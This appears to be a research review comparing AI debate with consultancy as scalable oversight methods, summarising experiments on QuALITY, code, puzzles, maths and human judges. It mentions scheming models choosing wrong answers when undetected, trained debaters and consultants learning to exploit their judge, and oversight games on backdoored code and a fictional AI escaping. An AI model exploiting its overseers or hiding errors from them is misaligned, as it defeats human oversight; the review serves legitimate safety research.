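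Roger's argument assumes that a case is equally convincing whether the judge hears it alone or alongside an opposing one. A researcher who works on scalable oversight objected in the comments that he could write plausible cases both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A non-expert might accept either one alone, he said, but in a debate the judge has to choose between them. If the wrong answer is easier to argue convincingly when the judge hears only one side, Roger's consultant will learn to argue for it. Roger accepted that interactions between arguments often matter, and thought that only experiments could show for which tasks they matter enough to make debate better.

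Another commenter, who had worked on the consultancy experiments, defended the even split on different grounds. He pointed out that if a model is known to be right 90% of the time, people can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising it. Starting both protocols from 50% keeps what the model already knows out of the score, so the score reflects what the judge learned from the exchange. He also thought that open consultancy should be compared with an equally open form of debate, in which training also shapes which answer the debaters argue for.

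This is a good defence of using assigned consultancy to measure what an opponent adds. But someone deciding whether to use debate also needs to know whether it works better than asking the model. Assigned consultancy doesn't show this, because nobody who wanted a model's advice would tell it to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Some later work has changed its baseline for this reason. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses open consultancy as its main comparison, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) tests ways of helping people who face an open consultant.

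*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes a measure that avoids choosing between the two. It compares the probability a judge gives the true answer after an agent argues for it with the probability the judge gives the false answer after an agent argues for that one. If the judge believes every agent, the two probabilities are the same and the difference is zero. The measure also requires no assumption about how often a consultant would lie. However, it measures how strongly a protocol rewards honesty, and a protocol could score well even if its verdicts were less accurate than the model's own answers.

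### When the model chooses what to defend

Kenton and colleagues measured open consultancy without running new sessions. They already had two consultancies for every question, one for each answer, and kept the one in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly, with access to the article if there was one. For *open debate*, they reused the same debates and labelled as the "protagonist" the debater whose side matched the model's own answer. Overall accuracy in open debate is therefore essentially that of ordinary debate, but the labels allow it to be broken down by whether the model's own answer was right.

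When an open consultant chose which answer to defend, judges were about equally convinced whether its choice was right or wrong, so they were very accurate when it chose correctly and very inaccurate when it didn't. In debate, where an opponent argued for the other answer, judges sided with the model's preferred answer less often. This made them somewhat less accurate when that answer was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

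Whether that trade raises overall accuracy depends on how often the protagonist model is wrong. On closed questions it is right 84% of the time, so a loss of one percentage point when it is right cancels a gain of more than five points when it is wrong. The same loss cancels a gain of more than seven points on extractive questions, where the model is right 88% of the time, and about two and a half points on questions with pictures, where it is right 71% of the time.

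The overall results are what one would expect from these ratios. On extractive questions, open consultancy gave higher accuracy than open debate. On closed questions and questions with pictures, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, while weaker judges did better with a consultant on closed questions. Kenton and colleagues corrected a filtering error in the first version of their paper that had understated the results for open consultancy with weak judges, so early summaries may understate them too.

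For getting correct answers today from a model like Gemini Pro 1.5, open consultancy is a better choice than debate on these tasks, and deferring to the model is simpler still. Kenton and colleagues care more about training, where a judge who approves wrong answers as readily as right ones will reinforce the model's mistakes. They think noticing when the stronger model is wrong is perhaps the most important thing a weak judge can do, and judges did this clearly better with debate. Two protocols with the same accuracy can therefore differ in value, because one may get nearly all of its accuracy from the consultant's knowledge while the other relies more on the judge's ability to spot errors.

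Assigned consultancy gives judges wrong advice far more often than real use would, but the breakdown shows that it isn't the worst case in every respect. Judges did about equally well with assigned and open consultants when the answer was right, but they did worse with an open consultant when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to models choosing wrong answers mostly on hard questions, whereas researchers also assign wrong answers on easy questions, where the judge is more likely to notice.

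None of this tests Roger's claim about scheming models. Kenton and colleagues' consultants defended answers they had given in good faith, and no one had trained them to persuade. A deceptive model could choose wrong answers whenever it expected them to go undetected, which would make its 88% much less useful.

### Training debaters by self-play

In the comparisons so far, debate has differed from consultancy in several ways at once. In a debate, the judge hears evidence for both answers, hears it side by side, and hears each debater reply to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, separates these differences. Its debaters are also trained, unlike those in most earlier studies.

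The debaters were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, adapted to take a whole QuALITY story as input. Arnesen et al. first trained the model to imitate speeches from debates collected by Michael et al. and Khan et al. They then trained it through self-play, in which the model debates a copy of itself and learns from the results.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which could see only the quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Before either the judge or the consultants were trained, the judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time. A judge that agreed so readily would have made consultancy a weak baseline, so Arnesen and colleagues trained it on human verdicts from the earlier experiments. Afterwards it agreed with the fully trained consultant in about half of sessions, as it should when half of consultants argue for the wrong answer.

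In each practice debate, one debater wrote two alternative speeches at every turn. With two turns, this produced four complete transcripts, and the judge stated its confidence in that debater's answer for each. A first speech earned the average confidence over the two transcripts that followed from it, and a second speech earned the confidence for its own transcript. Training then raised the probability of the better speech relative to the worse one. The method was a variant of direct preference optimisation, which usually treats one of two outputs as the outright winner. Here the target depended on the size of the difference:

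target preference for speech 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7(c₁ − c₂)))

where c₁ and c₂ are the judge's average confidences. If one speech led to 70% confidence and the other to 50%, the target was about 80%, so a narrow win counted for less than a decisive one. Two rounds of training each added 7,512 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions. The correct answers played no part in the reward, which would be essential if people used the method on questions they couldn't answer.

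Tests on 433 other questions from QuALITY's HARD subset showed that the training had worked. The starting model had an estimated win rate of 31% against the average version from the training run, and the final model had 67%. In direct matches, the final model beat the starting model 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy in debates between copies of the same model rose by four percentage points over the same period (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them in 36% of sessions at first and about half by the end, but became no more accurate.

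A four-point gain is small for such a large improvement in skill, but it is still the clearest evidence on QuALITY that training debaters to win can help the judge. Radhakrishnan's earlier attempt with Claude 2 found no such effect. The gain also can't come only from a model arguing less well against the answer it favors. When Arnesen and colleagues asked the starting model which answer it would rather defend, it chose the wrong one on 34% of questions. On those questions, any such effect should have weakened the case for the correct answer, yet accuracy still rose with the debaters' skill.

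By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though the figure varied so much that the drop is barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated their first. Debaters' success with the trained judge correlated closely with their success with an untrained GPT-4o (0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests that consultants had partly learned what worked on one particular judge. Such tactics presumably work less well when the judge can compare them with a speech full of evidence.

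### Both sides of the evidence, with and without rebuttal

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy, each of which added one element of a debate.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, arguing for an assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | One consultant for each answer, in separate sessions whose results are averaged | 72% |
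| Double consultancy | Both consultants in one transcript, neither having seen the other's speeches | 75% |
| Debate | Both debaters in one transcript, each having read the other's first speech before writing the second | 77% |

Moving from single to ensembled consultancy added four points, which shows how much hearing both cases helps even when the judge never compares them. A trusting judge might give answer A an 80% chance after hearing the consultant for A, and answer B a 70% chance after hearing the consultant for B. In single consultancy, that judge is right in one session and wrong in the other. Averaging the two sessions gives A a 55% chance, so if A is correct, the judge gets the question right. With averaging, judges only need to find the true case a little more convincing than the false one, however trusting they are.

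Showing the judge both cases together added three more points, presumably because it could then compare quotations directly. Letting the debaters reply to each other added the last two, so seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate did not depend on replies.

Even the last two points may have little to do with rebuttal, because the speakers in double consultancy had trained as consultants and those in debate as debaters. To isolate the effect of training, Arnesen and colleagues trained further models for a single turn. Speakers with one turn have nothing to reply to, so debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, and only the speakers' training differs. Judges were more accurate with debaters from halfway through training onward than with consultants from any stage, and the difference was significant except against the final consultant.

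Arnesen and colleagues conclude that exposure to evidence for both sides matters more than refutation. That seems right for these models, and it fits Khan and colleagues' finding that quotations alone helped the model judge more than quotations with arguments did. Having an opponent still helped, because competing against one taught the debaters to bring more evidence.

We can't generalise this to rebuttal by skilled debaters, because an 8-billion-parameter model may be bad at rebuttal. In one of the published debates, each side opens its second speech by saying that the other's argument rests on a misinterpretation, then largely restates its own case. Arnesen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the debaters failed to refute each other or whether they did so but the judge failed to benefit.

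Debate's advantage over double consultancy also varied by question. The two were nearly level, at 82.5% and 82.2%, on questions where the starting model had preferred the correct answer, but debate led by 65.7% to 62.0% where the model had preferred the wrong one. Nearly all of debate's small advantage came from questions that the debaters found hard, though Arnesen and colleagues don't report whether the two leads differ significantly.

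The same breakdown allows a rough comparison between debate and asking the debater. The starting model preferred the correct answer 66% of the time, so a judge who deferred to it would have scored eleven points below debate. For Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo, the estimate favored deferring to the debater. But the debater here had been trained to argue, not to answer, and its judge was a much more capable model that lacked only the story, which made debate's task easier.

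### The gains side by side

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points when the judge had been trained not to be credulous, by ten with human judges, and by 22 with Khan and colleagues' untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge. The studies differ in other ways too, so the judge's training may not explain the whole gap between nine and 22.

The next table compares debate's gain over assigned consultancy with its gain over unaided accuracy for the main studies of 2023 and 2024. The figures in brackets assume that Michael and colleagues' judges would have scored 50% unaided. The entries for Kenton and colleagues give only the direction of each difference because their judges varied so much.

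| Study | Judges and debaters | Gain over assigned consultancy | Gain over unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan | Trained Claude 2 judging Claude 2, hidden text | Not measured | 6 to 11 points |
| Michael and colleagues | People judging people, hidden text | 10 points | Not measured (about 34) |
| Michael and colleagues | People judging GPT-4, hidden text | −2 points | Not measured (about 28) |
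| Khan and colleagues | People judging GPT-4-Turbo, hidden text | 10 points | About 28 points |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo judging GPT-4-Turbo, hidden text | 22 points | 28 points |
| Kenton and colleagues | Four models judging Gemini Pro 1.5, extractive questions | Better | Better for three judges, no better for one |
| Kenton and colleagues | Four models judging Gemini Pro 1.5, closed questions | Better | Better for one judge, no significant difference for one, worse for two |
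| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini Pro 1.5 judging itself, questions with pictures | Better | No significant difference |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Trained GPT-4-Turbo judging Llama 3 8B, hidden text | 9 points (5 over ensembled, 2 over double) | Not measured |

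## When a stronger model's knowledge reaches a weaker judge

Debate can help a weaker judge who sees the whole problem, but in a 2026 experiment on programming and logic puzzles, it helped for only three of five pairs of models. The paper reporting it, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, proposes that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

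### A critic that is free to agree

Most of the earlier experiments gave the judge two ready-made answers. Elasky and colleagues had a stronger model, the proposer, write its own answer to each problem. The same model, acting as critic, then decided whether to agree with that answer. The proposer and critic argued for two rounds, writing at the same time, and a weaker judge marked the answer right or wrong. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended the same answer without a critic.

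The experiment used two problem sets, chosen partly because most of the alternatives were saturated or badly marked. The first was 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The second was 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a few examples show how one coloured grid turns into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts as correct only if every cell matches the target grid. The judge saw the full problem and the proposed answer, but not the hidden tests or the target grid.

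Plain accuracy would be a misleading score here. The largest Qwen model (from the Chinese company Alibaba) wrote a correct program for 74% of the contest problems, so a judge that approved everything would be 74% accurate without checking anything. Elasky and colleagues use *macro-F1* instead, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and then averages the two scores. For each kind of answer,

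F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

In the F1 for wrong answers, a hit is a wrong answer the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right answer it rejects, and a miss is a wrong answer it approves. If 74 of 100 programs are right and the judge approves all 100, its F1 for right programs is 148 ÷ (148 + 26), or 85%. Its F1 for wrong programs is zero because it never rejects one. The average of the two F1 scores is about 43%, compared with an accuracy of 74%.

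### Five pairs of debaters and judges

In every pair, the debaters could solve more of the problems than the judge could.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debaters' solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Debate's gain over consultancy (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
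| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

The three large gains are statistically significant. The other two results do not rule out a small benefit, since Elasky and colleagues estimate they could have missed a gain of up to three to five points. The puzzle results are also imprecise because there were few puzzles. The 95% interval is about 6 to 23 points for the Gemini pair and about 6 to 26 for the Claude pair.

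In the code results, debate did not help most where the debaters were furthest ahead of the judge. The code pair with the widest gap in solve rate, 65.2% against 52.0%, showed no gain. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair (open models from OpenAI) had almost identical gaps of 8.5 and 8.7 points, but debate helped only one of them. Both puzzle pairs had much wider gaps and both gained, so solve rates may still matter when the judge can hardly do the task. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles are much harder than the code problems, which makes it hard to separate their explanation from general differences in capability.

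Debate also beat having the judge mark the proposer's answer without reading any arguments. Kenton and colleagues did not find this advantage consistently on the closed questions they tested in 2024. Adding only the critic's opening assessment raised macro-F1 by 18.5 points for the larger Qwen pair, 17.7 for Gemini and 14.0 for Claude. A misleading consultant can't explain these gains, because the comparison includes no consultant's arguments.

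### Fewer wrong answers approved

In the three pairs that gained, debate helped mainly by reducing how often the judge approved wrong answers. False approvals fell from 16.0% of all verdicts in consultancy to 8.7% in debate for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Claude. False rejections were already rare in consultancy and changed by less than three points. About a quarter of the Qwen programs were wrong, so the larger Qwen pair's judge approved roughly 60% of the wrong ones after consultancy and about a third after debate.

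Elasky and colleagues care more about this error than the opposite one because they want to use the verdicts as training rewards, and a wrong rejection only withholds a reward the model should have received.

On the puzzles, the Claude judge wrongly rejected a right answer in 21.0% of cases and wrongly approved a wrong one in 16.0% when it saw only the proposed grid. After the proposer explained its answer, false rejections fell to 2.5% but false approvals rose to 27.7%. An explanation helps the judge recognise a correct rule it could not have found, but it also makes an incorrect rule look better. Adding the critic brought false approvals back down to 18.5% and kept false rejections below 1%. With the critic, the judge therefore improved on consultancy mostly by rejecting more wrong answers, and on working alone mostly by accepting more right ones.

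### A critic worth listening to

Checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, and it was in all five pairs. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems were right 76% to 91% of the time when they checked whether an answer was correct. But a critic's skill at checking helps the judge only if the critic checks better than the judge does alone. In the smaller Qwen pair, the critic's macro-F1 was just 0.7 points higher than the judge's alone, and in the gpt-oss pair it was lower. In the three pairs that gained, the critic was roughly 12 to 19 points ahead, based on the published counts.

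The best evidence that the debaters' lead over the judge matters comes from a rerun in which the researchers kept the larger Qwen pair's transcripts and replaced only the judge or its instructions. One replacement was a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters. The other was a simpler set of instructions, which left out the original advice to distrust the proposer's defence and work through the program independently.

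| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 69.2% | 83.3% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 77.4% | 84.7% | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.5% | 83.7% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 82.0% | 83.9% | 1.9 points (not significant) |

Debate scores hardly changed, while consultancy scores rose with every change that made the judge better at marking answers on its own, so the critic helped stronger judges less. The table also shows that half of the original 14-point gain came from instructions that made the smaller judge worse at consultancy. Elasky and colleagues accept 7.3 points as the better estimate. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with simpler instructions, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points in those experiments could be inflated in the same way.

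In the three pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 with the critic present was within three points of the critic's own. Someone who trusted the critic could therefore have taken its verdict without using a judge. The judge would matter more if the critic were trying to mislead, but these critics had no instructions to do so.

### Judges who check and judges who repeat

To find out how the judges reached their verdicts, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the program on an input. Among correct verdicts in the three pairs that gained, judges checked in 88% to 100% of cases in both consultancy and debate. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of cases with a consultant but only 31% with a critic. The smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% with a consultant to 53% with a critic, or to 25% when the critic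 gave only its opening assessment. No person verified these labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for a few mislabelled transcripts to explain.

In one contest problem, the critic's argument helped the Qwen judge find an error it had missed when working alone. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of linked points, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected a total only if it was smaller than the number of points, n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Working alone, the judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge then derived that minimum itself, made up a three-point case that neither debater had mentioned, and found that the program accepted an impossible total.

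The gpt-oss judge missed a similar opportunity on another problem. The critic correctly said that the program failed when the input was zero, although it misreported what the program would print. The judge then drew up a table of results as if the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

This is a plausible account of how a weak judge fails to use good criticism, but the five pairs can't show that checking matters separately from the critic's lead in accuracy, because the two pairs without a gain lacked both. Elasky and colleagues describe these null results as failures to use the critic's signal, yet by their own figures the critic was hardly more accurate than the judge. A careful judge might still benefit from a critic that is no more accurate overall but makes different mistakes, and none of the five pairs tests this.

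Elasky and colleagues have only five pairs, so they call their explanation a hypothesis that their experiments support, "not a law established at scale". *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* later states the finding without this caution, as a general rule that debate helps only when the debaters classify answers better than the judge, and leaves out the need for the judge to check.

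### One criticism is nearly enough

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening assessment. In the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly. With the later speeches, the smallest Qwen judge changed 104 rejections to approvals and 28 approvals to rejections, but its verdicts were no more accurate overall. Elasky and colleagues suggest a procedure that uses less compute, in which one model answers, another criticises once, and the judge decides. They suggest this only for marking answers, since later speeches might still be useful for training debaters.

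Rebuttals did not help here, which matches what Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues found on QuALITY. On QuALITY, though, a second adviser who never saw the first one's speeches helped almost as much as an opponent. In a preliminary test on the code problems, two independent consultants each wrote and defended an answer. Compared with a single consultant, this made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's macro-F1 by 5.6 points. This is probably because the second adviser on QuALITY had to defend the other answer, so it brought the evidence that the first had left out, whereas the second consultant in the code experiment defended its own program and had no reason to look for faults in the other one.

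These results also depend on a reliable answer key. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, debate appeared to do harm. Judges approved 90% of the programs that failed the tests after a debate, and 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced the difference to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. One task asked for a list of dates that included both the first and last day, but its test expected a list one day too short. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions, and the judge approved them, but they failed the test. An automated review later found at least one problem in 646 of the set's 1,140 tasks.

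### Tools that only the debaters have

Researchers can also create a gap by giving debaters a tool that the judge lacks. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) used a calculator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku argued for answers to 100 school mathematics questions from GSM8K with and without the calculator, while DeepSeek-V3 argued only without it. The judge, OpenAI's smaller model GPT-4o-mini, had no calculator.

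They scored how strongly each protocol rewards honesty, using the earlier measure, which runs from −2 to 2. The judge working alone scored 1.24, the four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and the four versions of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. When the judge works alone or reads a debate in which both sides write at once, the score equals 4p − 2, where p is the average probability the judge gives the correct answer. That average was therefore about 81% for the judge alone and about 85% after such a debate.

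This is a small gain, and little of it may have come from the calculator. The summary scores combine debaters that had the calculator with debaters that did not. The researchers also asked the model that wrote the wrong answers to make conceptual mistakes instead of simple arithmetic errors, because debaters with calculators would catch the arithmetic errors. A calculator does little to expose conceptual mistakes. A better test would use questions that only the tool can settle. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest code execution, web search and formal verification as tools for later work, and describe their own experiment as small and demonstrative.

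Consultancy scored far below the judge working alone. When the judge read a single argument without asking questions, the score was 1.23, so questioning the consultant seems to have made the judge easier to mislead. But the models' instructions also differed, since consultants were told to persuade the judge whether or not their arguments were correct.

### How oversight changes as the gap widens

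In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) vary the size of the gap between the stronger and weaker models. They describe oversight as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard. In their version of debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. They give each model a separate Elo rating for each role and compare these with its general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

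On TruthfulQA, judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues find this promising, because more capable debaters did not overpower the judge. But they note that the flat ratings are partly a result of the game's design, since a debater's extra skill supports the true answer in some debates and the false answer in others. The rise in judges' ratings is also ambiguous, because a more capable judge is more likely to know the answer already and could win more often without weighing the arguments any better.

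They then used the fitted ratings to estimate how well oversight would work in stages, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed. The estimates below are for a total gap of 400 points, at which the stronger model would win about 91% of direct comparisons.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
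|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest estimated success rate, as Elasky and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work, but it is less than two points above chance. A judge who flips a coin is right in half of all debates, whereas a Guard acting at random almost never wins the other games. Success generally falls further as the gap widens, and for debate it settles at about 50%, which means the judge learns nothing. These figures are projected from straight lines fitted to existing models, so they are better evidence for the direction of the trend than for any particular percentage.

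### Training through debate before a weaker judge

None of the models in these experiments had been trained to debate. In a 2026 study, Google DeepMind trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family to play two roles on competition-style mathematics problems: a generator that writes a solution and a critic that argues against it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times and did not change during training. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. The researchers used the answer key only to measure progress.

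The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% when the judge read solutions without a critic. A model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key.

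A two-point gain is modest. The researchers put more weight on the critic preventing the decline described earlier and keeping accuracy near its peak. On a real task without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than the difference in peaks suggests.

Rebuttals helped in a version of this experiment with a weaker judge. The researchers turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, which left it unlikely to solve the problems alone. Letting the generator answer the critic then made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised the generator's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, the extra turn showed no benefit in preliminary runs. Elasky and colleagues' null result on rebuttals may therefore not extend to much weaker judges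 or to debaters in training.

Google DeepMind also describes a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), which used a similar design with a Qwen3 model and easier mathematics problems. The generator's solutions became more accurate during training in that study too. Trained debaters can also learn to exploit the judge, as critics did in both projects.

In Google DeepMind's study, a weak judge assessed math problems with a single final answer and had to decide whether that answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. A critic could show that one step was wrong, but a flawed solution can still end in the right number. To be certain, the judge would have to solve the problem itself, which is the task it most needs help with.

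## Judges who start with a belief or already know the answer

In one experiment from 2026, the accuracy of people recruited online rose from 41% before reading debates to 58% afterward, while that of a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85% to 79%. Because the model was still more accurate than the people after the debates, comparing only the final figures would make the debates seem more helpful to the model.

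On QuALITY, a judge who can't see the story starts near 50%, so the starting point is seldom in doubt. But when judges know something about the topic, or think they do, their final score reflects both what they already believed and how the debate changed it.

### Two ways to measure the starting point

Kenton and colleagues measured unaided accuracy in a separate condition. This suits model judges because no memory carries over between sessions, so researchers can give the same model the same question with and without a debate. Human judges would remember the question, so researchers need different people or, as in Khan and colleagues' study, different questions. Comparing two averages also hides how individual answers changed. If accuracy is 70% alone and 76% with a debate, the debates may have corrected six answers in every hundred and spoiled none, or corrected 20 and spoiled 14.

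The other remedy is to ask the same judge for an answer before and after the debate. Researchers can then count how often a debate corrected a wrong answer, confirmed a right one or overturned a right one. Two studies do this with human judges: *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Salman Rahman and colleagues.

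Asking judges for their answer twice creates two problems. Committing to an answer early may make them reluctant to change it, and some will change it whatever they read in between. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) includes a control for the second problem. Its 14 model judges assessed answers with and without an accompanying explanation. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it went on to accept that answer in 36% to 39% of cases after seeing a plausible explanation, and in 10% after seeing an empty one that gave no support for the answer. So perhaps a quarter of the reversals with plausible explanations had nothing to do with the explanation's content. Carro and Rahman and their colleagues had no such control, although their consultancy sessions show what happens when people read something other than a debate before answering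 again.

### One hundred judges, 85 of them right

Suppose 100 judges each answer a question, and 85 are right before the debate. If the debate corrects a third of the 15 who were wrong, five judges switch to the right answer. If it also misleads 6% of the 85 who were right, five switch to the wrong answer, and accuracy is still 85%. If it misleads 10% of them instead, eight or nine switch to the wrong answer, and accuracy falls to 81% or 82%.

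Now suppose only 40 of the 100 answers are right at the start, and the debate again corrects a third of the wrong answers and overturns a tenth of the right ones. It corrects 20 and overturns four, so accuracy rises from 40% to 56%. Judges gain 16 points here, though they lost three or four in the earlier case while responding to arguments in the same way.

In general, if s is the share of judges who are right at the start, c the share of wrong answers that the debate corrects, and o the share of right answers that it overturns,

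change in accuracy = (1 − s) × c − s × o

Debate leaves average accuracy unchanged when the judge's starting accuracy, s, equals c ÷ (c + o), where c is the share of wrong answers that debate corrects and o is the share of right answers it overturns. If c is one third and o is one tenth, that point is about 77%, and debate helps on average below it and does harm above it. In practice, c and o won't stay fixed as s changes, because a well-informed judge's errors are probably harder to correct and its right answers harder to overturn.

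*SLMJury* (2026) describes a case close to the break-even point, though its small models discuss their verdicts with each other instead of listening to debaters. When three copies of one model disagreed at first, wrong arguments from the others swayed the correct copy in 35% to 40% of cases. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 87.0%.

### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. These included nuclear fusion, images of black holes and "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules. No specialist checked the statements. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research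 and then decided that such flights were not viable.

Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, with speeches of up to 100 words and no hidden text to quote. Each debater also had to keep to a broader position. For example, the debater assigned the false statement about supersonic flights had to maintain that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

The study split 507 people among five versions of the experiment. In the main comparison, 92 people read a debate and 80 questioned a consultant. Each person first said which broader position they believed and which of the two statements they thought was true, then judged one claim. The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false broader beliefs roughly equal, in some cases by randomly dropping people from the larger group.

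Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = .028, after correction for multiple tests). With consultancy it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change well within chance. The debates probably did inform people, although the debate group started below 50%, so answering more randomly would also have raised its accuracy. Of the 23 people who changed their answer, 19 changed from wrong to right. Random switching would have produced about 13 or 14 such changes, because there were more wrong answers to switch from. Still, 57.6% of 92 people is not clearly better than chance.

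Most of the gain came from people who held the false broader belief. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while accuracy among people with the true belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is significant on its own. In another version, 89 other people answered a question about a different claim on the same topic after the debate, and 58.4% of them were right. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the evidence is weak because the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%.

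Although the judges had no text hidden from them, the debaters still gave them facts they lacked. In the published debate about supersonic flights, the honest debater points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. For a reader who has never heard of Concorde, this is new information, much like a quotation from a hidden story, except that no program has verified it.

### People judging claims about COVID-19

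Rahman and colleagues chose a subject on which people already had firm opinions, COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed 121 fact-checked claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the debaters and the consultant. The researchers ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each with three rounds in which the judge could ask questions.

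This study did have an information gap, because the debaters and consultants received web pages that the judges could not open. Some were reliable pages that supported the truth, and others were misinformation that supported the opposite. A debater could therefore quote a source accurately and still mislead the judge because the source was wrong, whereas a genuine quotation on QuALITY at least comes from the text that settles the question.

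| Judges | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, the improvement in final scores from consultancy to debate was greatest for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, compared with 4.7 for sceptics. Relative to the judges' initial accuracy, debate produced a gain of about seven points in both groups. The groups differed in their response to consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

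One reason is that mainstream judges were more easily persuaded by a consultant who was wrong. When such a consultant contradicted a judge who had been right, mainstream judges kept the right answer in only 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. The two groups began with almost the same accuracy, so a person's general view of the pandemic did little to predict whether they could assess a particular claim. The results therefore apply better to people with some relevant knowledge than to people whose beliefs keep them from assessing claims.

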